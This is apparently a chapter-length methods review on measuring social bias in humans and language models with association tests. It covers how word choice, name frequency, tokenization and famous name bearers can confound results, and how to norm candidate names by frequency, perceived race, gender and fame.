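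The pleasant and unpleasant words can cause the same problem. Steffens and Plewe kept the male and female names in a gender IAT constant and changed only the pleasant words. Participants favoured women more when the pleasant words were stereotypically female, such as "beautiful", than when they were stereotypically male, such as "independent". Similarly, Bluemke and Friese found that West German participants preferred West Germans more strongly when the pleasant words fitted stereotypes of West Germans ("successful") and the unpleasant words fitted stereotypes of East Germans ("xenophobic").

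Greenwald and colleagues, in their guide to best practices, explain how a single word can distort the results of an IAT. A test that compares physical with mental illness might use "cancer" as one of its unpleasant words. When unpleasant words share a key with mental illness, that key is the correct response to "cancer", but participants slow down because cancer is a physical illness and they feel drawn to the other key. When unpleasant words share a key with physical illness, both meanings of "cancer" call for the same key, and participants speed up. As a result, all participants will seem to dislike physical illness more than they do.

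The choice of pleasant and unpleasant words hardly mattered in a much larger study. Axt, Feng and Bar-Anan (2021), in *The good and the bad*, drew words at random from a pool of 64 for ten IATs on subjects such as race, age and religion. Each word appeared in thousands of completed tests. No word consistently improved or worsened the tests, and including any one word changed the effect by at most 0.02 standard deviations on average. They then compared the best sixteen words, including "friend" and "poison", with the worst sixteen, including "triumph" and "disaster", in nearly 17,000 further tests, and again found no consistent difference. The best words did reveal a larger gap between Black and white participants on the race IAT, but with so many comparisons this could be chance. Even tests that showed only the words for the two labels, "good" and "bad", worked satisfactorily.

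The findings are compatible because, as Axt and colleagues point out, the earlier researchers had deliberately chosen words associated with the groups. All 64 words in the later study were plainly good or bad and had no special association with any of the groups, and words of that kind are more or less interchangeable. This is less reassuring about names and faces, which the study did not vary. The words were judged by whether they gave reliable scores that matched people's stated attitudes and differed between groups as expected. If the white faces in a race IAT were more attractive than the Black faces, this would bias the scores from every set of words equally, and the sets would still agree.

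### Choosing and checking items

The first requirement in Greenwald and colleagues' guide is that items be easy to sort. They also advise against negations such as "distrust", which people have to decode, and against words such as "cancer" that have a second tie to one of the groups. The last rule was among the most contested in the guide. Four of the 29 experts who judged it disagreed because they thought it would exclude words that work well.

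A test of stereotypes needs extra care because the traits may differ in how pleasant they are. To find out whether people link men with strength, for instance, a tester needs words for strong and weak, but "strong" is a compliment and "weak" is not. A preference for women could then hide the stereotype. Rudman and her colleagues solved this by including unflattering, neutral and flattering words of both kinds:

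| | Unflattering | Neutral | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | violent | loud | bold |
| Weak | feeble | quiet | delicate |

When pleasantness is balanced in this way, liking women more than men no longer favours either answer. A simpler solution is to contrast strength with warmth, which people value about as much, but the test then measures two stereotypes at once.

The guide recommends piloting items on a few people from the population the test is for. In the practice rounds, where participants sort the groups and the attributes separately, young adults should take 600 to 800 milliseconds on average and make errors less than 10% of the time. Testers should drop any item that even one pilot participant finds difficult. Words can vary in length and frequency, as long as neither differs systematically between the categories.

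Hogenboom, Schulz and van Maanen (2023), in *Implicit association tests*, examined how well checking items by response time and error rate works. They took the records of Americans aged 18 to 25 from 15 IATs on the public website Project Implicit and drew 10,000 random samples of 100 people for each test. An item passed in a sample if its average response time was under 800 milliseconds and its error rate was under 10%. Only 5.85% of the items passed in at least 95% of the samples. Another 78.44% passed in some samples but failed in too many others for a single sample to give a reliable result.

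Much of this instability is expected with a sharp cut-off. Suppose people take 790 milliseconds on average to sort a certain word, with a standard deviation of 200 between people. The average of 100 people then has a standard error of 20, so the word will pass in about seven samples out of ten, although nothing about it changes. The items came from established tests, so the low pass rate may indicate a problem with the limits rather than the items. Hogenboom and colleagues conclude that the criteria need revision.

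They also found that the same item could pass in one IAT and fail in another, so a tester cannot simply reuse an approved list. Hogenboom and colleagues give the example of "Jack", an ordinary male name in a test about careers but a risky one in a test about crime, because of Jack the Ripper. A check on the practice rounds may well miss such a case, because people can quickly sort "Jack" as male, just as they can quickly sort "cancer" as unpleasant. The problem appears only when names and attributes share keys.

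### Tests without reaction times

A language model does not press keys, so some of these problems do not apply to it. It does not respond faster by relying on whatever stands out, or slow down when it switches between sorting names and sorting words. The 800-millisecond limit does not apply either, but a tester can still measure the error rate by asking a model to sort the names by gender and checking which ones it gets wrong.

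A language model need not feel that a name is familiar for a similar problem to arise, because some names appear far more often than others in its training text. Names that people rate as equally familiar may still differ in how often they appear there. The model's answers and vectors come from that text, so the guide's standard for word frequency is too loose for testing models.

Salience could also confound tests of language models, even when they don't measure reaction times. A model asked to divide a list of words between Wendy and Latoya might give the odder words to the rarer name. Rothermund and colleagues' association-free control would reveal this, because it can work with choices as well as speeds. The tester replaces the pleasant and unpleasant words with ordinary words and meaningless strings. If the model assigns most of the strings to Latoya, part of the original result may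 have come from rarity. Apsel and Jones's test without social groups instead keeps the pleasant and unpleasant words and replaces the names.

The associations of individual items are the problem that carries over most directly to tests of language models, and they may distort a model's results more than a person's. In an IAT, participants who see the label "British" have to treat Margaret Thatcher as a British person, whatever else they think of her. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) has no such label, so everything that the training text connects with the listed words can affect the score. In Bai and colleagues' Word Association Test, names such as Julia and Ben can be the labels, so any peculiarity of either name affects every answer. Axt and colleagues found that neutral words are interchangeable, but their participants could see the category names, so the finding doesn't show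 that different lists of names will produce the same result in a model.

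## How can frequency, tokenization and famous bearers look like social bias?

A language model may link a name with unpleasant words just because the name is rare, even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about the people who have it. A typical positive word is used more often than a typical negative one. Programs that compute word vectors also tend to put common words near common words and rare words near rare ones, whatever the words mean. Rare names can therefore end up closer to negative words, and common names closer to positive ones.

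Here is an invented example in which each vector has only three numbers:

| Word | Being a name | Pleasantness | Commonness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare name | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Pleasant word | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unpleasant word | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

The common name and the rare name are both completely neutral, but the common name has a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the pleasant word and −0.11 with the unpleasant one, so its association score is 0.22. The rare name scores −0.22. A Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) comparing a list of such common names with a list of such rare names would give an effect size close to the maximum of 2, because the effect size divides the difference between the lists' mean scores by the spread of all the scores, and only commonness makes these scores vary.

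### Tweets from 214 American areas

Van Loon and colleagues found this effect in real text. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States, mostly from 2010 to 2014. Few areas had enough tweets to train good word vectors from scratch, so they trained one model on a mixture from all the areas, then trained a separate copy further for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They ran a WEAT with Black and white names on every copy and compared the scores with five other measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

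The table gives the strength of each link on a scale where 0 means no link. The standard controls include poverty, education and population. Name frequency is the share of Black names among the test names that appeared in an area's tweets.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Self-reported bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
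| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Name frequency | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard controls barely change the link with implicit bias, but controlling for name frequency reduces it to 0.06 and leaves none of the five links statistically significant. Where few Black people live, tweets contain few Black names, and those names get a worse WEAT score.

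Areas with a more "anti-Black" WEAT score had less racial resentment and less segregation, a pattern that fits a measure of how few Black people live in an area better than a measure of hostility. The score's positive correlation with implicit bias may also reflect the share of Black residents. The IAT averages included all respondents, and Black respondents tend to show less preference for white people, so an area with few Black residents could have a higher average even if its white residents were no more prejudiced than those elsewhere.

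These results are strong evidence against using WEAT scores to compare prejudice between places without checking name frequency. They do not show how prejudiced the residents were or whether their tweets were hostile, and the study could have missed a weak link between hostile language and prejudice. The results also do not establish that name frequency explains all five links, because the segregation figure is −0.12 under every set of controls and loses significance only because its margin of error grows. Because the study compared areas with one another, it cannot show how much of the overall preference for white names in the original WEAT came from frequency.

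### Gender scores in shuffled text

A more direct test of whether a score depends on frequency is to destroy every association in the text and recalculate the score. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) did this with the English Wikipedia in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They scored each word by its average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average similarity to eight male ones. Common words scored closer to the male words with both of the standard methods they used to compute word vectors. Rare words also scored closer to the female words with one of these methods, GloVe.

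They then shuffled all 1.7 billion words of the text five times. Each word still occurred as often as before, but its neighbours were now random, so the text could not contain a stereotype. Common words still leaned male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million, which places "he" nearer to other common words.

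In a WEAT on two lists of names with equal frequencies, this lean should affect both lists alike and largely cancel out. It does not cancel out when a researcher scores words one at a time, for instance to find out which occupations a text associates with men.

Valentini and colleagues recommend an alternative that counts words directly:

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{near a female word})}{P(x \mid \text{near a male word})}$$

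Suppose "nurse" makes up 6 of every 100,000 words near the female words and 2 of every 100,000 near the male ones. The score is then log 3, or about 1.1 towards female. Both figures are rates, so it doesn't matter that the text contains more male words. In the shuffled text, the score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, the score is noisy for rare words, and it misses links between words that share contexts but seldom appear together, as synonyms often do.

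Some gender associations remain after controlling for word frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models associate abstract words with masculinity more than they do concrete words. The association ran in this direction in 10 of 12 models when frequency was controlled, and in 11 when only the rarest fifth of the words were considered.

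### Frequency in later models

The models discussed so far give each word one fixed vector. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, which might have removed the problem. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) used 3,757 American first names to examine four early models of this kind (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet). They counted how often each name appeared in the models' training text, or in the closest available copy of it. In the web text used for T5, the median count was 163,014 for white men's names and 16,843 for Black women's names.

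In BERT, rarer minority names were more strongly linked with unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. But with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation was −0.02, and in the other three models it ranged from −0.14 to 0.23.

Gender stereotypes in BERT showed the opposite pattern. The more common a woman's name was, the more strongly BERT associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of 0.55). This may be because a name has to appear often in the training data before a model can learn a stereotype about it. Low frequency can therefore hide a bias as well as look like one, so a test that uses rare female names may underestimate how strongly the model stereotypes common ones.

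Frequency also affects the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that common words tended to get higher scores as one-word answers in all ten models for a prompt with the word "best" and in seven for a prompt with "worst". Part of the reason is that positive words are common, which should raise the scores of common words as "best" answers and lower them as "worst" answers. After the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but appeared in eight for "worst". Positivity therefore probably explains much of the effect for "best", but it cannot explain the effect for "worst".

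### Names in one piece or several

A language model reads text in units called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common strings usually have their own token, and other words take several. "Emily" may be one token, while "Emilee" is two, "Emi" and "lee". The names look nearly identical to a human reader, but the model has a single vector for the first and has to combine two for the second.

Frequent names are more likely to be single tokens, so the effects of frequency and tokenization are hard to separate. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) separates them by comparing strings that only just made it into a model's vocabulary with strings that only just missed it. Strings near the cutoff are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference there is probably due to tokenization. Models gave significantly more probability to strings that were single tokens. Most of the experiments used small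 English models, but the same effect could distort any test that compares the probabilities of two names.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether tokenization could explain why models treat demographic groups differently. They put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in a wrong answer made BERT more likely to choose it. The pattern of errors differed between Black and white women's names even when every name was a single token. Within the same group, it also differed between single-token names and names split into several tokens. Both ethnicity and tokenization therefore seemed to affect the errors. However, the names were not matched on frequency in text, so frequency may explain some of the difference between single-token and multi-token names.

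The largest study of the question is Nayeem and Rafiei's *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026). They ran 497,583 first names through the tokenizers of 12 models, which split names in eight distinct ways. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12 models, and 23,095 were single tokens in at least one. In a filtered sample of 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations, 49.8% of male names and 25.7% of female names were single tokens in at least one model. The share was 64.8% for white men's names and 12.1% for Black women's names. Among names with the same length and number of bearers, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times higher for male names than for female names.

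To find out whether this affects what a model computes, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three models, Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other took two or three tokens in all three. They formed the pairs within eight groups, one for each combination of four ethnic categories and two genders. Within each group they kept the 25 pairs with the lowest values of

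$$B + \tfrac{1}{4}(L + D) + \tfrac{3}{2}(R + S)$$

where $B$ is the difference in the logarithm of the number of bearers, $L$ is the difference in length, $R$ and $S$ are the differences in the share of bearers who belong to the group's ethnic category and gender, and $D$ is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. For example, take two names with the same first letter, one with 400 bearers and six letters, the other with 300 bearers and five letters. If 85% and 80% of their bearers are white, and 98% and 96% are women, the sum is 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.03, or about 0.64.

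Each prompt described a candidate's record and ended by asking for one adjective to describe the person. At a middle layer of the model, the researchers read off the probabilities of a few adjectives and added them up with weights. For a fellowship application, "excellent" counted 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a medical case the scale measured concern, so "worried" counted 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88. Half of the pairs served to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half gave these results:

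| Task | Average gap | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average gap at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Medical (concern) | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

A positive gap means the single-token name scored higher. The average gap at the middle layer was positive for every task in all eight demographic groups, so a different mix of groups on the two sides of the comparison cannot explain it. Names matched on ethnicity and gender can evidently still differ as inputs to a model.

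The effect on people with those names is less clear. Qwen accounts for more than nine tenths of each average, and the effects in Llama and Ministral are tiny. In a wider set of eight models, 23 of the 32 gaps were positive. The single-token names also scored higher on medical concern, so they did not simply get more favourable treatment. In the models' final output, the hiring and medical gaps had reversed, and the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero.

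Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, so they describe tokenization as a predictor of the gaps rather than their cause. This limit is serious because their matching rule uses the number of Florida voters with a name, which can differ greatly from how often people write it. Tokenizers usually give single tokens to strings that are frequent in text, so the single-token name in each pair was probably also the more frequent one. The gaps may be due to frequency, tokenization or both.

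Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a name had little effect on which names their models chose. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nayeem and Rafiei's results. Bhetwal and colleagues used only popular names and looked at final choices, where Nayeem and Rafiei also found that the pattern changed.

### Names with a famous bearer

A language model may associate a first name mainly with one person. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested which word language models predicted after a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. The probability rose to 99% when the name came at the end of a sentence about a CNN report, and was still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

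A tester could easily pick Donald as an ordinary man's name, since it was among the 15 most common in the 1990 US census. But GPT-2 also associated the name with a politician's reputation. Its completions of sentences beginning "Donald is a" had an average negativity of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for a typical name, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. In another experiment, the researchers swapped names in reading-comprehension questions. One model changed its answer after 10% of swaps on average, but after 35% of those involving Hillary. Gender cannot explain this difference, because both names in each swap had the same gender.

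The template can also affect which person a name evokes. After "Marco", GPT-2 predicted "Rubio" with a probability of 98% in the news sentence and "Polo" with a probability of 68% in a sentence about a biography. Training text matters too. Given only a first name, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, produced the surname of the matching person in the news for half of the names tested, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for none.

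Current models seem better at telling a famous person from someone who shares part of the name. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) paired the names of 995 public figures with other full names. Some shared only the first name or only the surname, some differed by one letter, and some were unrelated. The study inserted each name into short texts, such as one about a person who likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, and asked three models for the person's occupation. The models had to rely on the text alone, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless gave the famous person's real occupation in 17% of cases, though never for names that shared only a first name or surname. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered correctly.

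Fame also affected judgments of merit. When the models had almost no information about an applicant, a famous name raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points out of 10 in GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 in Gemini. The Gemini effect appeared again in a separate set of names, but the GPT-5.6 Luna effect was weaker there and no longer significant. Sharing only a first name with someone famous had no reliable effect. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5, so an effect would have been hard to detect in its ratings.

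Wang and Song's results don't rule out that first names still carry traces of famous people, because they always supplied a surname. An unfamiliar surname after "Donald" indicates that this is a different Donald, and a test that uses "Donald" alone lacks that clue. Fame also doesn't always make a model more likely to choose a name. In an experiment described in *Characterizing Bias* (2025), a Chinese model chose each of two celebrities' names less than 1% of the time, when random choice among the 20 names would have given 5%.

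Research on models' internals helps explain why a full name can have such a specific effect. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one well-known person, place or organisation. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, while its recall for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The evidence was weaker in the six other models.

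The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, so changing a letter may not make a famous name anonymous. When asked whom the altered names resembled, the three models in Wang and Song's study identified the right celebrity in 66% to 95% of cases. But a model that can identify a resemblance when asked may not use it in other tasks. In the texts about walks and gardens, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's details for only about 1% of the altered names.

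A model's judgments of who is well known may come from how often people are mentioned in its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model whose training text is public. The model's judgments followed the number of mentions in that text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia.

The number of times two things appear together also matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that two models of about 7 billion parameters consistently formed a simple internal link between the two halves of a fact once the two had appeared together about 1,000 or 2,000 times in the training data. A model may therefore fail to connect a woman with her prize because few texts mention both, even if it has no general tendency to link prizes with men.

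### When frequency is part of the answer

Whether frequency is a confound depends on what the test is for. Van Loon and colleagues wanted to use WEAT scores to measure hostile language, and the rarity of Black names distorted that measure. For a company checking its résumé-screening tool, rarity may be part of the harm. If the model ranks an applicant named Lakisha low because her name is rare in the training text, correcting the test for rarity would make the model look fairer than it is.

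The two questions call for different numbers. In the equation from the award test, $y = \beta G + \gamma F + e$, now let $G$ be 1 for white men's names and 0 for Black women's names, and let $F$ be the base-10 logarithm of frequency instead of fame. If the groups differ by $\delta$ in average log frequency, the expected gap between them is $\beta + \gamma\delta$. In the text used for T5, the median white man's name was about ten times as frequent as the median Black woman's name, so $\delta$ is roughly 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, names typical of each group will differ by 0.3, but names matched on frequency will differ by only 0.1. The company needs the first figure because its applicants have typical names, while a researcher who asks whether the model treats the groups differently for reasons other than frequency needs the second.

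The difference in frequency may have social causes, such as whose lives people choose to write about. Wolfe and Caliskan describe frequency of representation as one of the variables that make up race and gender in American culture. Valentini and colleagues call the frequency gap between "he" and "she" a type of bias in itself, but one that researchers can measure by counting words. It makes sense to measure frequency and stereotyping separately, because a text can mention women rarely without stereotyping them, and the two problems have different remedies.

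A model may also use frequency as evidence. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how models learn to judge which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text (the correlation between log size and log frequency is 0.62), so the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable guess. A model choosing between two people for a lifetime achievement award could use a similar rule, since people write more about those who have achieved a lot. Matching the names on frequency would show what the model does without that rule, but not how it chooses between real candidates, whose names differ in frequency partly because of their achievements and partly because of whom people write about.

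## How are candidate items measured before they are used?

To separate gender from fame and frequency, a tester needs to measure all three for every candidate name. Psychologists call this stage *norming* and the published tables of measurements norms. They have compiled norms for words for decades, mainly so that two word lists in an experiment differ only in the property under study. Names need some of the same measurements and several others.

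### What psychologists record about words

Most of the standard properties affect how quickly people recognise a word:

| Property | What it measures | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the word occurs in a body of text | Faster for common words |
| Familiarity | How well people say they know the word | Faster for familiar words |
| Age of acquisition | The age at which people think they learned it | Faster for words learned early |
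| Concreteness | Whether the senses can experience what it names | Faster for concrete words |
| Emotional tone | How positive or negative the word is (valence), and how exciting or calming (arousal) | Faster for emotional words than neutral ones |

Frequency is measured by counting, and the other properties are usually measured by asking people to rate words. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, asked 829 people from the University of Glasgow community to rate 5,553 words on nine scales. Participants saw the words in lists of 101 or 150 and rated the whole list on one scale before starting the next scale. Besides the rated properties in the table, the scales covered how easy a word is to picture, how big the thing it names is, how much control it suggests, and how feminine or masculine it seems.

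The researchers discarded answers that took less than 600 milliseconds, about 3% of the total, because people who answered that fast were often just repeating the same rating. That left about 33 ratings per word on each scale, and the published norms give their average and standard deviation. To check the averages, the researchers compared the ratings of 55 words that appeared in two separate sets of lists, and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the scale. The gender ratings also correlated at 0.96 with an older set of norms, but the arousal ratings correlated at only 0.62 and 0.66 with two others. People evidently agree much more about which words are masculine than about which are exciting, though these raters were mostly young women at one university.

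How many raters a tester needs depends on how well they agree. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, suggest starting with 12 and calculating the reliability of their average ratings, which is roughly the correlation to expect with the averages of another group of the same size. If the reliability $r$ falls short of a target $R$, the tester has to multiply the number of raters by

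$$\frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}.$$

With a reliability of 0.6 and a target of 0.8, the factor is 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7, so the tester needs 32 raters. (The guide's own example arrives at 1.6 and about 19 raters, apparently because it leaves out the division by 0.6.)

Norms can also reveal a confound before the test begins. In the Glasgow ratings, words rated as more feminine also tended to be rated as more positive, with a correlation of 0.42. A researcher who chooses words only by their gender ratings will therefore probably get a feminine list that is more pleasant than the masculine one.

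### The Zipf scale

A raw count means little without the size of the text it came from. Researchers often report occurrences per million words, but van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, argue that this misleads people into treating one per million as the bottom of the scale. About 80% of the distinct words in their 201 million words of British television subtitles are rarer than that, and nearly half of the effect of frequency on recognition speed occurs among such words. They proposed a logarithmic scale named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf:

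$$\text{Zipf} = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per million words}) + 3$$

On the Zipf scale, "dumpling" is about 3, "muffin" 4, "bedroom" 5 and "years" 6. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its frequency per million words, plus 3. The word "she" occurs 3.5 million times in the 1.7-billion-word Wikipedia text from the shuffling experiment, or 2,059 times per million words, so its Zipf value is log 2,059 + 3 = 6.31. A name that occurs 340 times in the same text has a frequency of 0.2 per million and a Zipf value of 2.30.

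Each point on the scale is a tenfold difference. The median white man's name and the median Black woman's name in T5's training text are about one point apart.

The Zipf scale is logarithmic, so a word that never occurs in a text would have no Zipf value. To avoid this, Van Heuven and colleagues add 1 to every count and slightly enlarge the assumed size of the text. An unseen word then gets a Zipf value of 0.70 in the full set of subtitles, but 2.23 in the much smaller set from a channel for preschool children. Zipf values for rare names are therefore comparable only if they come from the same text or from texts of similar size.

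For people, frequency makes very little difference above 10 occurrences per million, or a Zipf value of 4, so psychologists can often treat two common words as equally easy. But the word vectors trained on shuffled text had a large male lean for words with Zipf values above about 3.8, so testers working with word vectors should match common words on frequency too.

### What to record for a name

| Property | Source | Common problem |
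|---|---|---|
| Births by sex and year | Official birth records | They count bearers of a name, not mentions of it |
| Occurrences in text | A large body of text, ideally the model's training data | Rose, Mark and Grace are also ordinary words |
| Race of actual bearers | Voter or birth records | People may not connect the name with that group |
| Perceived gender, race, age and class | Surveys | Answers vary with the surname and the respondent |
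| Number of tokens | The tokenizer of the model under test | The number differs between models |

Birth records show how strongly a name is associated with one sex and how old its bearers are likely to be. In the United States, the Social Security Administration publishes the number of boys and girls given each name for each year since 1880, except for the rarest names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* provides racial data on 136,000 first names, based on the race that voters reported in the voter files of six southern states.

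Token counts have to come from the tokenizer of the model being tested. Nayeem and Rafiei found that DeepSeek's tokenizer has single tokens for 4,998 first names and Aya's for 20,020. The tester should also count tokens with the name already in the template, because a space before the name can change how a tokenizer splits it.

### Validated names

Records of who has a name do not show what other people infer from it. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 field experiments that had used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment or one other list.

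Gaddis took 200 first names from New York birth records, choosing 80 as Black names, 80 as white names and 40 as Hispanic names. Gaddis chose nearly all of the Black and white names because most of the children with the name had mothers of that race. Nearly 7,900 people on a website for small paid tasks each saw 20 of the names, some with a surname and some without, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each.

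The names meant to signal the same group varied widely in how often respondents perceived them as intended. With a typically Black surname, more than 95% of respondents perceived DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% perceived Bria, Sade and Jasmine that way. A quarter of the 80 Black names fell below 75%. On average, 75% of respondents perceived a Black first name as Black when it appeared alone, compared with 82.5% when it had a Black surname and 66.5% when it had a white one.

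This spread can change the result of an experiment. Suppose employers reply 10 percentage points less often to applicants they believe to be Black and treat everyone else alike. The measured gap will be 9.5 points for a name that 95% of employers perceive as Black, but only 6 points for a name that 60% perceive as Black. Gaddis describes three experiments on similar questions that reached different conclusions about discrimination. One, which signalled race with generic or white first names and Black surnames, found no discrimination. The names may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

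Choosing the most recognisable Black names tends to select names whose bearers had less educated mothers. Respondents perceived 92% of the Black names whose bearers had the least educated mothers as Black, but only 60% of those whose bearers had the most educated mothers. Researchers can use birth records to separate race from mothers' education. About 92% of the children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris' mothers.

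In *Validated Names Selection*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide a larger database for choosing names by several properties at once. They combined common first names and surnames into 600 full names, and 4,026 respondents judged the race, education, income and citizenship of people with those names. The database has more than 44,000 judgments, or about 74 per name.

Even the clearest names were ambiguous to some respondents. The names recognised most often in each group were Thomas Wagner (white, 93%), Wei Li (Asian, 91%), Lakisha Jackson (Black, 89%), and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez (Hispanic, 87.5% each). Respondents recognised names from their own group 85% of the time and names from other groups 71% of the time, so the same list can signal group membership more reliably to some people than to others.

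For other traits, testers can use *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023), which provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them.

### Measuring fame

Fame belongs to a particular person, so a tester has to measure it with full names. One way is to ask people which names they recognise. *Word prevalence norms for 62,000 English lemmas* (Brysbaert, Mandera and colleagues, 2018) used an online study of more than 220,000 people to estimate the share of people who know each word. A share of people is easier to interpret than an average rating, such as 4.6 out of 7.

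Some respondents will claim to recognise people they don't know, so the list should include invented names. If 61% of respondents recognise a real woman and 20% recognise the invented people, a simple correction for guessing gives (0.61 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 51%. Asking what the person is known for is better, because respondents are much less likely to guess the answer.

Another measure is how often readers open the person's Wikipedia page. Page views are free and cover a huge number of people. Each page is about one person, so unrelated people with the same name don't inflate the measure, as they would inflate a count of the name in text. But page views measure curiosity during a certain period. They jump when someone dies or appears in a new film, and a person everybody already knows may attract few readers.

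The tester can also ask the model who the person is and check the answer against known facts. This is the most direct test of what the model can connect with the name. Invented names are useful here too, because a model may make up a plausible career for someone who does not exist.

These measures can disagree badly. Someone who became famous after the model's training data ended will have many page views and high recognition, but the model will have no information about them. A nineteenth-century politician may appear in thousands of digitised books and be unknown to most people alive today. The study of a model's popularity judgments found a similar disagreement between Wikipedia and the training text. If a tester needs only a few dozen names, the simplest solution is to keep those on which the measures agree.

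### Counting names in the training text

The best measure of a name's frequency for a model is its count in the model's training data. Researchers can make this count for fully open models such as OLMo 2, Pythia and Apertus, whose developers publish that data. The developers of Llama and DeepSeek release the weights but not the data, so researchers can't count names directly for those models.

Searching trillions of tokens from beginning to end for each name would take far too long. A tool called infini-gram avoids this with an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it. All the places where "Gladys Knight" begins are then next to each other in the index, and the tool only has to find the first and the last. It halves the remaining search range at each step, so with a trillion positions it needs only about 40 steps to find each end.

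The resulting count is exact, but it can include unrelated uses of a name and miss relevant ones. A search for the first name "Jordan" also matches the country, and a search for "Gladys Knight" misses sentences that call her only "Knight" or "she". The tester can read a sample of the matches to estimate how many refer to a person. If a model's training data is secret, a count from a large open collection of web text is a reasonable substitute, though the tester cannot check how close it is to the true count.

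### Human measures and model-specific measures

For frequency and tokenization, the model's own figures are better because they describe its input. For the target concept, people should decide which names count as Black, because a claim that a model treats Black applicants worse is about what people mean by those names. Asking the model which group each name suggests is still useful, because a name that it doesn't connect with a group can't be used to test how it treats that group.

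Sometimes researchers need to measure the model's own associations. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told 11 models that a familiar word had a new meaning, for example that "doctor" meant "forest", and measured how much the word's usual associate, "hospital", interfered. Wang also used a separate prompt, without the new definition, to measure how strongly each model preferred that associate. A stronger preference predicted more interference, even after Wang controlled for Zipf frequency and the number of tokens. Human norms would have been a poor substitute because they cannot capture differences between models.

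### Norms from language models

Human ratings are expensive. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, calculates that collecting ten ratings for each of 40,000 words on a single property would cost at least $4,000 at the American federal minimum wage. Trott therefore gave GPT-4 the human raters' instructions and compared its answers with theirs. On the Glasgow scales, the correlation was 0.81 for concreteness, 0.76 for valence and 0.71 for familiarity, but only 0.47 for gender association.

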